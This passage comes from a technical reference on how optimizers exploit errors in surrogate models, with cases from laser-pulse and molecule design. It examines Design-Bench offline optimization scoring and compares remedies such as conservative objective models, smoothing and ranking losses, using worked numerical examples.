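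The researchers tested two of their generators in the simulator. The diffusion model gradually turns random noise into a pulse, and the LSTM, a recurrent network, produces the pulse one value at a time. The diffusion model's pulses missed the requested outcomes by an average of 1.93% in the surrogate's predictions and 2.07% in the simulator. The LSTM's pulses missed by an average of 1.65% and 2.01%, respectively.

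Several features of the study help explain these small gaps. Existing pulses had already achieved the outcomes targeted in the test, so the generators did not have to exceed known performance. The training data included many variations on high-performing pulses, so the surrogate had examples in the region that matters for design. The generators also learned to reproduce known pulses before the surrogate began to influence their training, because their early pulses could have been too unlike the surrogate's training data for its scores to be useful.

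In a second test, the researchers started with 60 pulses that already performed well and sought a 10% higher energy yield without using more laser energy. They generated 20 candidates for each pulse and selected the one with the highest predicted yield. The selected candidate had to reach the requested yield according to the surrogate, and its frequency content could change only within a set limit, to keep it similar to the original.

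In the simulator, the diffusion model's selected pulses increased the yield by 17.7% on average, and 86% of them exceeded the 10% target. The other 14%, about eight of the 60, did not, even though the surrogate had predicted that they would reach it. The LSTM's pulses increased the yield by only 2.8% on average. If they also passed the filter, their average predicted gain was at least 10%, which implies a prediction gap of at least 7 percentage points. The paper does not report the predicted gains, so this cannot be confirmed. Choosing the best of 20 candidates would not explain such a gap, because the LSTM always produces the same pulse for a given request.

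The researchers also tried optimizing 12 parameters of the pulse directly on a surrogate. They report that this often produced pulses outside the surrogate's training distribution, where its predictions were unreliable. The average outcome error was 10%, which they attribute to 12 parameters being too few to capture a pulse's fine structure. This approach is the closest to ordinary surrogate-based optimization, but the paper gives no simulator result for it. The two generators' small gaps therefore do not show that a direct search would be equally safe.

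### Molecules: using a second model as the check

Drug designers can train a model to predict whether a molecule is active against a biological target, then search for molecules that score highly. Checking a result properly means making the molecule and testing it. To check results without making the molecule, Renz and colleagues (2019) proposed control scores, which are predictions from other models that the search did not use. Langevin and colleagues (2022) describe this method in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*.

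Renz and colleagues took three datasets from ChEMBL, a database of measured molecular activity. They split each dataset at random into two parts with the same ratio of active to inactive molecules, then trained three classifiers:

| Score | Training data | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization score | First part | Guides the search |
| Model control score | First part, with a different random seed | Reveals errors specific to one trained model |
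| Data control score | Second part | Also reveals errors specific to one set of training data |

All three classifiers were random forests, which are collections of decision trees, and each classifier's score is the fraction of its trees that vote "active". If the search raises the optimization score while the control scores stay low, it may be exploiting features that only the first model associates with activity.

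How much a control score reveals depends on whether the two models make the same errors. Return to the normal-error model used for the optimizer's curse, in which true values have variance t² and prediction errors have variance s². Suppose that a second model is equally accurate and that its errors have a correlation ρ with those of the first. If the first model predicts V for a design, measured from the mean, the second model's expected prediction is

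[(t² + ρs²)/(t² + s²)] · V

The expected true value is V · t²/(t² + s²), so the average drop from the first prediction to the second is a fraction 1 − ρ of the gap between the first prediction and the expected true value. In the earlier example with t = 4 and s = 3, the selected design had a predicted value of 16.9 and an expected true value of 10.8, a gap of 6.1. A second model with unrelated errors would predict 10.8 on average, so the drop would equal the whole gap. With ρ = 0.5, it would predict 13.9 on average, and the drop would be half the gap. With ρ = 1, both models would give the same prediction, so comparing them would not show the gap.

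The data control score is the more demanding check because models trained on the same data are likely to share many errors. But both parts of the dataset come from the same collection of molecules. If that collection contains nothing like a generated molecule, both models may score it too highly for the same reason. A low control score is therefore a useful warning, but a high one is weaker evidence that the molecule is active.

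Langevin and colleagues argue that the molecule generator is not the only cause of a low control score, because part of the divergence was already present in the data and models. The calculation above shows how this can happen, since the second model's prediction is lower on average even when the search only chooses from a fixed list. A model may also give high scores to molecules that resemble active ones in its training data, while a model trained on the other part of the data, without those examples, may score them lower.

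One way to separate these causes is to take existing molecules that no model has seen, pick those with high optimization scores and calculate their control scores. If the drop from optimization score to control score is as large as it is for generated molecules with similar optimization scores, the generator has added nothing to the divergence. If the drop is larger for the generated molecules, the search has probably found additional errors. The optimization score is too high in both cases, but more consistent predictive models would reduce an existing divergence, whereas restricting the search would help more if it is moving into regions where the models disagree.

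### What simulations and laboratory tests add

Running a simulation on the selected design measures the surrogate's error directly, which a second model cannot do, but it does not reveal whether the objective leaves out properties the design needs. *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (2024) gives an example from docking, in which a program fits a molecule into a model of a protein and scores how well it binds. When a molecule generator optimized only the docking score for the protein ClpP, its best molecules were heavy, dissolved readily in fat and scored poorly on a standard measure of drug-likeness.

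The study calls this objective "highly exploitable", but the example does not show surrogate exploitation. The generator used the docking program itself, so running the program again would confirm the good scores. The study included this single run to illustrate the problem, not to measure how often it occurs.

A laboratory test can reveal errors in the surrogate, the simulation and the objective, but only if someone can make the design. *The Synthesizability of Molecules Proposed by Generative Models* (2020) points out that a molecule's computed score is "completely inconsequential" if chemists cannot make and test it. The study therefore tracked the best score among molecules that appeared synthesizable as well as the best score overall. Adding a simple estimate of synthesizability to the objective increased the proportion of top candidates that appeared synthesizable. An optimizer could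 exploit that estimate too, because it is also an approximation.

Tests on old experimental data provide weaker evidence, because those data contain no newly optimized designs. The laser-pulse researchers adapted their models to data from 300 past fusion experiments, holding back 30% of the experiments for testing. The surrogate's error was 8% on those experiments, compared with 1.4% on simulated data. They did not fire any of the newly generated pulses, so the prediction gap for an optimized pulse in a real experiment is still unknown.

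## What do offline optimization benchmarks show, and how far can they be trusted?

Researchers compare methods for offline search, also called offline model-based optimization, on shared benchmarks such as the popular *Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022). On some of its tasks, plain gradient ascent on a neural surrogate found much better designs than any in the data, but on others it returned worse designs than it started from. These results are good evidence that surrogate-based search can fail. The benchmark's scores are a poor guide to which method is safest, though, because each method is scored on the best of 128 attempts, and in some tasks the "true" score comes from another learned model.

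### How Design-Bench scores a method

Each task consists of a dataset of designs with known scores and an evaluator that the method may not use during its search. In TF Bind 8 and TF Bind 10, the goal is to find short DNA sequences that bind strongly to a particular protein. In Superconductor, the goal is to find the chemical formula of a material that superconducts at a high temperature, and in ChEMBL, a molecule that scores highly in a laboratory test. In Ant and D'Kitty, the design is the body of a simulated four-legged robot. In Hopper, it is the 5,126 weights of a neural network that controls a hopping robot, and in NAS (neural architecture search), it is the structure of an image classifier.

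To leave room for improvement, Trabucco and colleagues hide the best designs in most of the datasets. They remove the top 40% of the Ant and D'Kitty designs, for example, and the top half of the TF Bind 8 sequences. A method trains on the rest and returns 128 candidates, and the evaluator gives each candidate a raw score y. The normalized score is

(y − y_min) / (y_max − y_min)

where y_min and y_max are the lowest and highest scores in the full dataset, including the hidden designs. A score above 1 therefore beats every design in the full dataset, and a score below 0 is worse than all of them. The main results give the highest score among the 128 candidates, averaged over eight runs. An appendix gives the median candidate's score.

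Other papers use different scales. The survey *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines y_min and y_max using only the data that the method can see. The best visible TF Bind 8 sequence scores 0.439 on the Design-Bench scale, so a candidate that scores 0.977 there would score about 2.2 on the survey's scale. *Learning Design-Score Manifold to Guide Diffusion Models for Offline Optimization* (2025) scales Superconductor differently from the other Design-Bench tasks. Scores from two papers are comparable only if both use the same scale.

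A method can find a design that scores higher than any in its dataset without any information about the hidden designs. Trabucco and colleagues give the example of maximizing −x² − y². If the data contain the designs (0, 1) and (1, 0), which both score −1, a method that learns to treat the two variables separately can combine their best values into (0, 0), which scores 0.

### Results for plain gradient ascent

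The gradient-ascent baseline trains a neural network on the visible data, then takes 200 gradient steps from each of the 128 best visible designs to raise the network's predicted score. The "best visible" column below gives the score for returning those starting designs unchanged. The last column gives the highest score among the seven methods that are not versions of this baseline.

| Task | Source of the true score | Best visible design | Gradient ascent, best of 128 | Gradient ascent, median | Best other method, best of 128 |
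|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF Bind 8 | Laboratory measurements | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.609 | 0.973 |
| TF Bind 10 | Laboratory measurements | 0.467 | 0.657 | 0.474 | 0.730 |
| Superconductor | Learned model | 0.400 | 0.518 | 0.476 | 0.503 |
| ChEMBL | Learned model | 0.605 | 0.307 | −1.772 | 0.633 |
| NAS | Training the classifier | 0.436 | 0.433 | 0.433 | 1.079 |
| Ant | Simulation | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.134 | 1.214 |
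| D'Kitty | Simulation | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.509 | 0.949 |
| Hopper | Simulation | 1.000 | 1.035 | – | 2.056 |

Gradient ascent did at least as well as the specialized methods on TF Bind 8 and Superconductor, where even its median candidate beat the best visible design. Trabucco and colleagues consider gradient ascent competitive with complex generative methods on four of the eight tasks. The TF Bind 8 result is less impressive than it looks, because the visible data contain half of all possible sequences, so the surrogate seldom has to predict anything unfamiliar. Kim and colleagues consider both TF Bind tasks too constrained to separate good methods from simple ones.

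Ant is the clearest failure. The starting points included the best visible design, which scored 0.565, yet the best of the 128 final designs scored only 0.293 on average. If the surrogate fitted that starting design accurately and the ascent raised its predicted score, the final prediction was above 0.565. The surrogate then overestimated the resulting design's score by at least 0.27, more than a quarter of the range of scores in the full dataset. Averaging five networks instead of using one raised the best final score to 0.445, still below that of the best starting design.

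These results also depend on settings that a designer would have to choose without seeing any true scores. On Hopper, gradient ascent did 1.4 times worse when Trabucco and colleagues did not put the design variables and scores on a common scale. They also found gradient ascent sensitive to the number of steps, which they fixed at 200. They left choosing this number from offline data to future work.

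### When to stop the search

Design-Bench scores gradient ascent only after its last step, so its results do not show whether the search passed through better designs on the way. The worked example from the start of this reference shows how a search can do so. In that example, the true performance is 4x(1 − x), and beyond x = 0.4 the surrogate continues in a straight line with slope 0.8. If each step moves x by 0.1 times the slope, gradient ascent from x = 0.4 goes as follows.

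| Step | x | Predicted value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.09 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 1.15 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 1.22 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 1.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.96 | 1.41 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.44 | 0.00 |

The predicted value rises at a steady rate, while the true value peaks after one step and then collapses. With the same surrogate and optimizer, a designer would report success if they stopped after one step but complete failure if they stopped after eight. They could not tell from the predictions when the true value starts to fall.

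*SOO-Bench* (Qian et al., 2025) argues that an offline search should therefore try to stay above the best score in the dataset throughout, not just reach the highest final score. The benchmark includes tasks from satellite operation, materials science, structural mechanics and car manufacturing, some of them with constraints. Researchers can make a task harder by narrowing the range of the training data. The benchmark's stability measure uses the true scores of all the designs along the search path. In the example above, only two of the eight steps beat the starting design, so the search is unstable even though it passes very close to the optimum.

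A stability score can help a designer choose a method before starting, but not decide when to stop a particular search, because calculating it requires the true score at every step. It also does not measure the prediction gap.

### The best of 128 candidates

Taking the highest of 128 scores can make an unreliable method look dependable. If each candidate independently has a probability p of being good, the probability that at least one is good is

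1 − (1 − p)¹²⁸

If each of 128 candidates succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.9% for p = 0.05 and 72% for p = 0.01. If the candidates are almost identical, they succeed or fail together and the chance falls towards p, so scoring a method by its best candidate favours methods that return varied candidates.

This scoring method is reasonable for a laboratory that can test 128 molecules in one batch, but it is a poor guide for an engineer who will build a single design, because finding the best candidate takes 128 high-fidelity evaluations. For the ShapeBench passenger car, at 90 core-hours per simulation, those evaluations would take about 11,500 core-hours.

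CMA-ES, the evolutionary method described earlier, shows that a method can score well under this rule even when many of its candidates are poor. On Ant, it has the highest best-of-128 score of any method, 1.214, though this varies widely between runs (standard deviation 0.732). Its median score is the lowest of any method, −0.045, and varies little (standard deviation 0.004). So in a typical run, at least half of its candidates were worse than every robot in the full dataset.

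The choice between best and median also changes the overall ranking. ChEMBL and Hopper have no usable medians, but all ten methods can be compared on the other six tasks by average rank, where 1 is best.

| Method | Average rank, best of 128 | Average rank, median |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative objective models | 3.7 (first) | 5.2 (seventh) |
| CMA-ES | 4.3 (second) | 5.0 (sixth) |
| Gradient ascent on the average of five networks | 5.8 (seventh) | 4.1 (first) |

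A claim that one method beats another on Design-Bench can depend entirely on which candidate the researchers count. When that choice changes, conservative objective models, which train the surrogate to give unfamiliar designs low scores, drop from first place to seventh, and gradient ascent on an averaged surrogate moves up. Many of the differences between methods are small compared with the variation between runs, so the median ranking is not definitive either.

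These ranks include a correction to the published results. On three tasks, the main table lists the same scores and standard deviations for model inversion networks, a generative method that produces a design from a desired score, as for the averaged gradient-ascent baseline. This looks like a copying error, because the raw scores in the appendix differ. On Ant, the raw scores give a normalized score of about 0.91, not the printed 0.445.

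### When the "truth" is another learned model

Nobody can synthesize and test every superconductor that a method proposes, so Design-Bench scores the proposals with a random forest trained on all 21,263 materials in the dataset. The ChEMBL task also uses a random forest. Trabucco and colleagues acknowledge that these models may be inaccurate, but argue that the tasks are worth including because many real design problems require physical experiments. They also point out that the models are trained on additional designs withheld from the search methods.

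On held-out data, the rank correlation between the evaluators' predictions and the measured values is about 0.92 for Superconductor and 0.71 for ChEMBL. Trabucco and colleagues chose this ChEMBL test because most of the others gave a correlation below 0.5. Like any held-out score, these figures may not apply to the designs that an optimizer selects.

A search method has no access to the evaluator's scores, so it cannot search for the evaluator's errors directly. It can still benefit from those errors if its own surrogate makes the same ones. Control scores for molecules have the same weakness. The surrogate and the evaluator share much of their training data, since the 17,010 visible superconductors make up 80% of the evaluator's data. Trabucco and colleagues warn that gradient ascent can produce invalid designs, and a random forest predicts a critical temperature for an impossible formula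 just as it does for a real one. Kim and colleagues describe such evaluators as vulnerable to manipulation.

Choosing the best of 128 candidates by score also makes the evaluation itself subject to the optimizer's curse. If the candidates are equally good and their scores have independent normal errors with standard deviation s, the highest score is about 2.6s too high on average.

A learned evaluator can also underestimate good designs. A random forest's prediction is an average of values from its training data, so it can never exceed the highest of them. If a method discovered a material that superconducts at a higher temperature than any in the dataset, the material could not score above 1 on Design-Bench.

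For the same reason, a random forest cannot predict less than the lowest value in its training data. A score of 0 should correspond to that lowest value, yet the published median ChEMBL scores are about −1.8 for nine of the ten methods. The methods also rank in a different order on the raw ChEMBL scores than on the normalized ones. Until someone explains these discrepancies, the ChEMBL results are weak evidence about any method.

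Learned evaluators are common in other benchmarks too. Twelve of the 20 scientific design tasks that Kim and colleagues list use one. Several engineering tasks in their survey, including crash safety and rocket injector design, replace the original simulation with a fitted formula. A method that does well on such a task has optimized the formula, and its designs may perform differently in the simulation.

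### Newer comparisons

More recent studies report different rankings, but these usually come from researchers testing their own method. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 methods on five Design-Bench tasks. Its new method, which learns from sequences of gradually improving designs, had the best average rank, but that rank was 3.1, so it did not win every task.

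A ranking based on 25,000 robots also may not apply to an engineer with far less data, such as the 60 simulations in the power-module study described earlier. Most Design-Bench tasks provide thousands of designs, which *Guided Trajectory Generation with Diffusion Models for Offline Model-based Optimization* (2024) calls impractical in most cases. In *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks*, Fadhel, Tran and colleagues (2026) found that errors in a surrogate's slope grew significantly as they reduced the training data for a four-variable test function. They also report that an earlier method, which trains the surrogate to match the true slopes, works well with large datasets but poorly with small ones.

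Theory also limits what any ranking can guarantee. Qian, Wang and colleagues review proofs by Balkanski and Singer about functions that are easy to minimize when an optimizer can query them, and easy to learn accurately on average from samples. For some of these functions, whose values lie between 0 and 1, no offline method using a reasonable number of samples can guarantee a design whose value is much less than 1/2 above the minimum. The samples are enough to learn the value of almost every design, but not the hidden grouping of variables that determines where the minimum is. Qian, Wang and colleagues also prove that, for certain classes of problem, it is enough for the surrogate to be accurate at the designs the optimizer visits.

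Kim and colleagues conclude that the field still lacks a robust way to estimate a surrogate's uncertainty. They also observe that existing benchmarks often leave it unclear whether a higher score comes from a better surrogate, a better search or chance.

### Which claims need a high-fidelity check

The Ant result is solid evidence that optimizing a surrogate can make designs worse, because the same simulator scored the starting and final designs. The TF Bind 8 result is equally solid evidence that this does not always happen, since laboratory measurements exist for every possible sequence. Neither conclusion depends on a learned evaluator, and both hold for the median candidate as well as the best one.

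A higher score alone does not show that a new method reduces surrogate exploitation. The method may score higher because its surrogate overestimates fewer designs, because its optimizer searches better, or because its 128 candidates are more varied. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to publish the predicted score of each returned design next to its true score. This would take almost no extra work on the TF Bind tasks, because the true scores are already in a table.

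Any claim to have found a better superconductor or drug molecule needs a laboratory test, however high the benchmark score. Similarly, for the robot tasks, Trabucco and colleagues say they do not expect the best simulated body to be the best real one. Engineers also cannot determine from benchmark scores how much of a predicted drag or stress reduction will remain in a high-fidelity evaluation of the selected design.

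## Can the surrogate be trained to leave less to exploit?

Training can make a surrogate harder to exploit, but only by adding assumptions about designs that the data do not cover. Ordinary training fits the surrogate to the data and leaves its predictions elsewhere almost unconstrained. Conservative objective models, the best-known remedy, lower the surrogate's scores where the search is likely to find overestimates. This prevents some severe failures, but it can also score good designs too low, and choosing how much to lower the scores requires true scores that an offline designer does not have.

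### Conservative objective models

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, train the surrogate against the same kind of search that will later use it. The training repeats these steps:

1. Start from designs in the data and take 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current surrogate. The surrogate probably overrates the designs where the ascent ends.
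2. Adjust the network to lower its scores for those designs and raise its scores for the training designs, while still fitting the known scores.
3. Increase the penalty weight if the ascended designs still score too far above the data, and reduce it otherwise.

The loss is

½ E_data[(s(x) − y)²] + α (E_ascent[s(x)] − E_data[s(x)])

Here s(x) is the surrogate's prediction, y is the known score and α is the penalty weight. E_data averages over the training designs, and E_ascent averages over the designs that the ascent reached.

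The straight-line surrogate from the first worked example shows what one update does. It matches f(x) = 4x(1 − x) up to x = 0.4 and then continues with slope b = 0.8, so it predicts 1.44 at x = 1, where the true value is 0. Suppose that training can change only b and a constant c, initially 0, that shifts every prediction. If the data are spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, their average value is 0.587. Gradient ascent from any of them ends at x = 1, so the loss is

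½c² + α[(c + 0.96 + 0.6b) − (c + 0.587)]

The derivative of this loss is 0.6α with respect to b and c with respect to c. With α = 1 and a learning rate of 0.5, one update lowers b by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, from 0.8 to 0.5, and leaves c at 0. The prediction at x = 1 falls from 1.44 to 1.26. Two more updates lower b to −0.1. The surrogate's highest point is then at x = 0.4, where the predicted and true values are both 0.96.

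The term that raises the scores of the training designs stops the model from reducing the penalty just by lowering every prediction equally. Without it, the derivative of the loss with respect to the constant offset c would be c + α, and training would settle at c = −α. This shift would not change which design the optimizer selects.

A suitable α depends on the scale of the scores, so Trabucco and colleagues set it indirectly. They put all scores on a common scale and choose a limit, τ, on how much higher the ascended designs may score than the data, on average. Training raises α when the gap exceeds τ and lowers it when the gap is smaller. The final search takes 50 steps, the same number as the ascents penalized in training, so it should not travel further than they did.

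They also prove that, if α is large enough, the surrogate does not overestimate the ascended designs on average. The proof assumes a limit on how steep the true function and the surrogate can be, and a simplified model of how neural networks learn. Because the guarantee holds only on average, an optimizer that picks the highest prediction can still pick an overrated design. A designer also cannot work out from the proof how large α has to be.

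### Results in 2021 and since

Trabucco and colleagues reported that conservative training averaged a normalized score of 0.985 across seven Design-Bench tasks, counting the best of 128 candidates. The next best method, gradient ascent on the average of several networks, scored 0.852. Much of that lead came from the Hopper task, where conservative training scored roughly 2.06, about 1.3 times the next best method's 1.586. It averaged about 0.81 on the other six tasks. CbAS (conditioning by adaptive sampling), which uses a generative model to keep its search near the data, averaged 0.79 on those six but only 0.14 on Hopper.

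The effect of conservatism is clearer in the median candidates. The table covers six of the tasks, including UTR, where the goal is to find a DNA sequence that leads to high ribosome loading.

| Task | Best visible design | Plain gradient ascent, median | Conservative training, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.519 |
| D'Kitty | 0.884 | 0.509 | 0.885 |
| Hopper | 1.000 | 0.092 | 0.375 |
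| UTR | 0.593 | 0.593 | 0.608 |
| TF Bind 8 | 0.439 | 0.609 | 0.497 |
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.476 | 0.386 |

Conservative training helped most on the three robot tasks, where plain gradient ascent had made most designs much worse. On TF Bind 8, where plain gradient ascent already worked, conservative training removed about two-thirds of the improvement. On Superconductor it removed all of the improvement, although the "true" scores for that task come from a learned model. On Ant, D'Kitty and Superconductor, the median candidate scored close to the best visible design, as expected if the search barely left the data.

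Trabucco and colleagues also tracked true scores during the search. Plain gradient ascent did well if it stopped at the right step, but its designs soon got worse after that. With conservative training, the scores stayed high as the search continued, so it mattered less when the search stopped.

Recent comparisons give only a rough idea of how conservative objective models rank now. The main benchmark table in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Lyu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) omits them because it covers only methods published since 2024. The seven methods in that table score between 0.811 and 0.988 on TF Bind 8. The 2021 score of 0.945 for conservative training would rank fourth among them, but this is weak evidence because it comes from a single easy task and a separate set of runs.

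### The cost of conservatism

In the worked example, the updates that corrected the prediction at x = 1 also lowered the prediction at x = 0.5, the best design in the range, from 1.04 to 0.95. Its true value is 1. The search now stops at x = 0.4 and finds no design better than those already in the data. Conservative training cannot separate good unfamiliar designs from bad ones, because it has no true values for the designs it penalizes.

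Held-out data cannot show how strong the penalty should be. If the limit on the excess is 0.5 on the example's own scale, training can stop once b has fallen to 0.21, because 0.96 + 0.6 × 0.21 − 0.587 is about 0.5. The line still rises, so the optimizer selects x = 1, the worst design. With a limit of 0.3, training pushes b below zero and the optimizer selects x = 0.4. Both surrogates fit the data perfectly and have a held-out error of zero.

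Trabucco and colleagues respond that a designer does not need to tune τ for each problem. They used τ = 0.5 for every task with continuous variables and 2.0 for every task with discrete ones. This suggests that a default value could work on new problems, but they could only confirm that these values worked from true scores. They also report that raising τ made the search more stable on the two tasks they tested, which is surprising because a higher τ permits larger overestimates. This leaves a designer unsure whether to raise or lower it.

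Another response is to accept the lost improvement. If a failed design would be dangerous or very expensive, a result close to the best known design may be worth more than a chance of something better. Lyu and colleagues suggest that in high-risk settings a method might even propose no design.

Fadhel and colleagues instead try to prepare the surrogate for unfamiliar designs. They fit Gaussian processes, which are statistical models of smooth functions, to the available data and use them to generate many artificial objectives. They search these objectives for sequences of progressively better designs, and train the surrogate on the patterns the sequences share before fine-tuning it on the real data. This lets the design search go further from the data, but it works only if the true objective resembles the artificial ones.

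### Smoothing the surrogate

*RoMA* (Yu, Ahn and colleagues, 2021) targets the small ripples that mislead gradient ascent. It adds random noise to the design variables during training, which discourages the network from changing its prediction sharply over short distances. Averaging the surrogate from the earlier example over such noise illustrates the intended effect. That surrogate, for f(x) = −x², had an error of 0.01 sin(100x), and gradient ascent from x = 1 stopped at x = 0.44. Averaging over normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 multiplies the ripple by exp(−(100 × 0.03)²/2) = 0.011. Gradient ascent would then stop within 0.006 of the best design, x = 0.

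Yu and colleagues also train the network to stay accurate when its weights change slightly. At each step, they look for the small weight change that increases the error most, then train the network to reduce the error under that change. They set the maximum size of the change to the largest value at which training remains stable, which they can find without using true scores.

RoMA adjusts the weights again before every step of the search. At the current design xₜ, it looks for nearby weights θ that minimize

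‖∇s(xₜ; θ)‖ + α(s(xₜ; θ) − s(xₜ; θₜ₋₁))²

The first term makes the surrogate flatter at the current design, and the second discourages a large change in its prediction there. The search then follows the gradient of the adjusted surrogate.

Smoothing cannot correct a trend that is smooth but wrong. Averaging a straight line over noise gives the same line, so the surrogate in the first worked example would still rise towards x = 1. Flattening the surrogate at each step could slow or stop the search, but not reverse its direction. Trabucco and colleagues add that smoothing may not help when the true objective is rough.

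Yu and colleagues report that their method scored best on four of six Design-Bench tasks and second best on the other two. Its average score was 1.705, compared with 1.687 for the next best method, and conservative objective models scored lower still. A lead of about 1% does not establish that smoothing is the better defence.

### Considering every possible score

The next best method in that comparison was NEMO, which Fu and Levine designed to reduce unjustified confidence (*Offline Model-Based Optimization via Normalized Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, 2021). It divides the range of scores into bins, typically 20 or 40, and keeps one network per bin. To assess a design, it adds the design to each network's training data, labelled with that network's bin. It then takes the probability each network assigns to its own label and divides these probabilities by their sum.

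Suppose there are three bins, with scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. For a design close to several good ones, the data contradict the low labels, and the three networks might give their own labels probabilities of 0.02, 0.08 and 0.90. These already add up to 1, so the expected score is 0.08 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 1 = 0.94. For a design far from the data, nothing contradicts any label, and each network might give its own label a probability of 0.9. Dividing these by their sum gives each label a probability of one third, so the expected score is 0.5. The optimizer therefore chooses the design near the data, even if an ordinary network would have scored the distant one higher.

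The expected score for unfamiliar designs moves towards the middle of the range, which is not always cautious. If most known designs score below the middle, an unfamiliar design gets a higher expected score than a typical known one. The method also takes more computation than training one network. Fu and Levine reduce the computation by updating every network slightly at each search step instead of retraining it, so the result only approximates the full calculation.

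### Reweighting the data during the search

A surrogate with limited flexibility cannot fit every region equally well, and ordinary training does not favour the region where the search is heading. Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020), in *Autofocused oracles for model-based design*, retrain the surrogate as the search moves. Their method applies to searches that draw designs from a probability distribution and shift it towards high scores. Each training design xᵢ receives the weight

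wᵢ = p_search(xᵢ) / p_data(xᵢ)

so designs that the search is now likely to propose count more.

Reweighting reduces the amount of data that the surrogate effectively learns from. Fannjiang and Listgarten measure this with the effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ². If 990 designs have a weight of 0.1 and ten have a weight of 50, the effective sample size is 599² / 25,010, or about 14. Training then emphasizes the right region but relies on very few examples, so the surrogate's errors may grow. Taking the square root of every weight is a compromise that raises the effective sample size to about 246.

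Reweighting the training data cannot add information about a region that contains no data. Fannjiang and Listgarten report that autofocusing tends to improve designs and does no harm when it fails to help. But in the comparison by Trabucco and colleagues, adding autofocusing to CbAS lowered its average score from 0.699 to 0.687. Most of the differences on individual tasks were small, but the Superconductor score fell from 0.503 to 0.421.

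### Matching differences and order

Since an error shared by every design does not affect which one the optimizer selects, Hoang and colleagues designed MATCH-OPT to match the slopes of the true objective rather than its values. Berguin's networks needed derivative data for this, but MATCH-OPT uses only pairs of designs with known scores. For designs x and x′, with Δx = x′ − x and a difference Δz between their scores, Fadhel and colleagues give the loss as

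(Δz − Δx · ∫₀¹ ∇s(x + tΔx) dt)²

The integral adds up the surrogate's slope along the line from x to x′, so its product with Δx is s(x′) − s(x). The loss is therefore the squared error in the predicted difference between two designs. If training draws the pairs at random, the average loss is twice the variance of the surrogate's errors. Ordinary squared error equals that variance plus the square of the average error, so the only change is that the loss ignores a constant offset. Any larger benefit must come from how the method chooses its pairs or approximates the integral. The straight-line surrogate has no error at any training design, so its loss is zero and this training would not correct it.

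Ranking losses discard the size of the difference as well. Tan and colleagues (2025) train a surrogate, RaM, only to put designs in the right order. Lyu and colleagues developed a version called distribution-aware ranking (DAR). If x₁ is better than x₂, its loss is

max(0, 0.4 − (s(x₁) − s(x₂)))

so the surrogate has to score the better design at least 0.4 higher. In 90% of the training pairs, one design comes from the best fifth of the data and the other from the rest. In the remaining 10%, both come from the best fifth.

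A ranking surrogate's output ranks designs but does not estimate drag, stress or any other physical quantity. Its prediction gap is therefore meaningless, and a designer can judge the surrogate only by the true performance of the designs it selects. The surrogate also does not predict how large an improvement to expect.

On five Design-Bench tasks, DAR had an average rank of 1.6 among seven methods, ahead of RaM at 2.6 and MATCH-OPT at 4.0. The differences between DAR and RaM are small. DAR scored 0.941 on Ant and RaM scored 0.940, and RaM is ahead on Superconductor. The ranking also depends on settings. With a margin of 0.1 instead of 0.4, DAR matched RaM on D'Kitty and scored below it on the other four tasks, although Lyu and colleagues describe DAR as robust to these choices. An offline designer would have no true scores to help choose between the two margins.

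### Does theory favour ranking over regression?

Lyu and colleagues claim that ranking losses have strictly tighter guarantees than regression, which is ordinary training on squared error. They first divide all designs into a near-optimal group, whose true values are within a chosen tolerance of the best, and a group containing the rest. The ranking error is the probability that the surrogate fails to score a random near-optimal design above a random design from the rest. For a surrogate trained by ranking, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

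ranking error ≤ training ranking error + 2C + 3√(ln(1/δ)/2m) + Δ

where C measures the surrogate's flexibility and m is the number of training designs. The term Δ measures the mismatch between the training pairs and the pairs that matter for optimization. For regression, their bound is

ranking error ≤ (8/γ²) × [training squared error + 2C′ + 3√(ln(1/δ)/2m)]

where C′ is the corresponding measure of flexibility and γ is the smallest difference in true value between a near-optimal design and one of the rest.

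The factor 8/γ² appears because the surrogate can reverse a pair only if its two errors add up to at least γ. At least one error must therefore be γ/2 or more, and a small average squared error limits how often that happens. The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.1, the factor is 800, so an average squared error of 0.01 gives a bound of at least 8 on a probability, which cannot exceed 1. If the true objective varies continuously, some designs lie just above the near-optimal threshold and others just below it, so γ is zero and the bound places no limit on the probability.

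The regression bound has no mismatch term because its proof assumes the training data is an even mixture of near-optimal designs and the rest. Offline datasets are rarely like that, and Design-Bench removes the best designs from most of its tasks. A mismatch term would make the regression bound even looser, so omitting it does not favour ranking. But the two theorems still rest on different assumptions. Even under the same assumptions, a lower upper bound would not prove that ranking selects better designs, because the actual error may be far below either bound.

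The claim that mismatch dominates the error also comes from the ranking bound. The statistical terms shrink with more training data while the mismatch remains, but with little data the other terms may be larger. Lyu and colleagues then bound the mismatch by the average distance from near-optimal designs to the data, plus a constant. They describe the constant as typically small, but their proof sets it to the largest distance between any two training designs. In the first worked example, the designs within 0.04 of the best value lie between x = 0.4 and x = 0.6, at an average distance of 0.1 from the data. The constant is 0.4, so it adds four times as much to the bound as the average distance, which is meant to explain the difficulty.

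Their experiment supports this more directly. They trained surrogates on the worst 60% of designs for the Branin function, a two-variable test problem with three equally good optima. Ranking errors increased for squared error, RaM and DAR as the test included designs further from the training data. DAR had the lowest error throughout and recovered all three optima, while the surrogate trained with squared error missed one.

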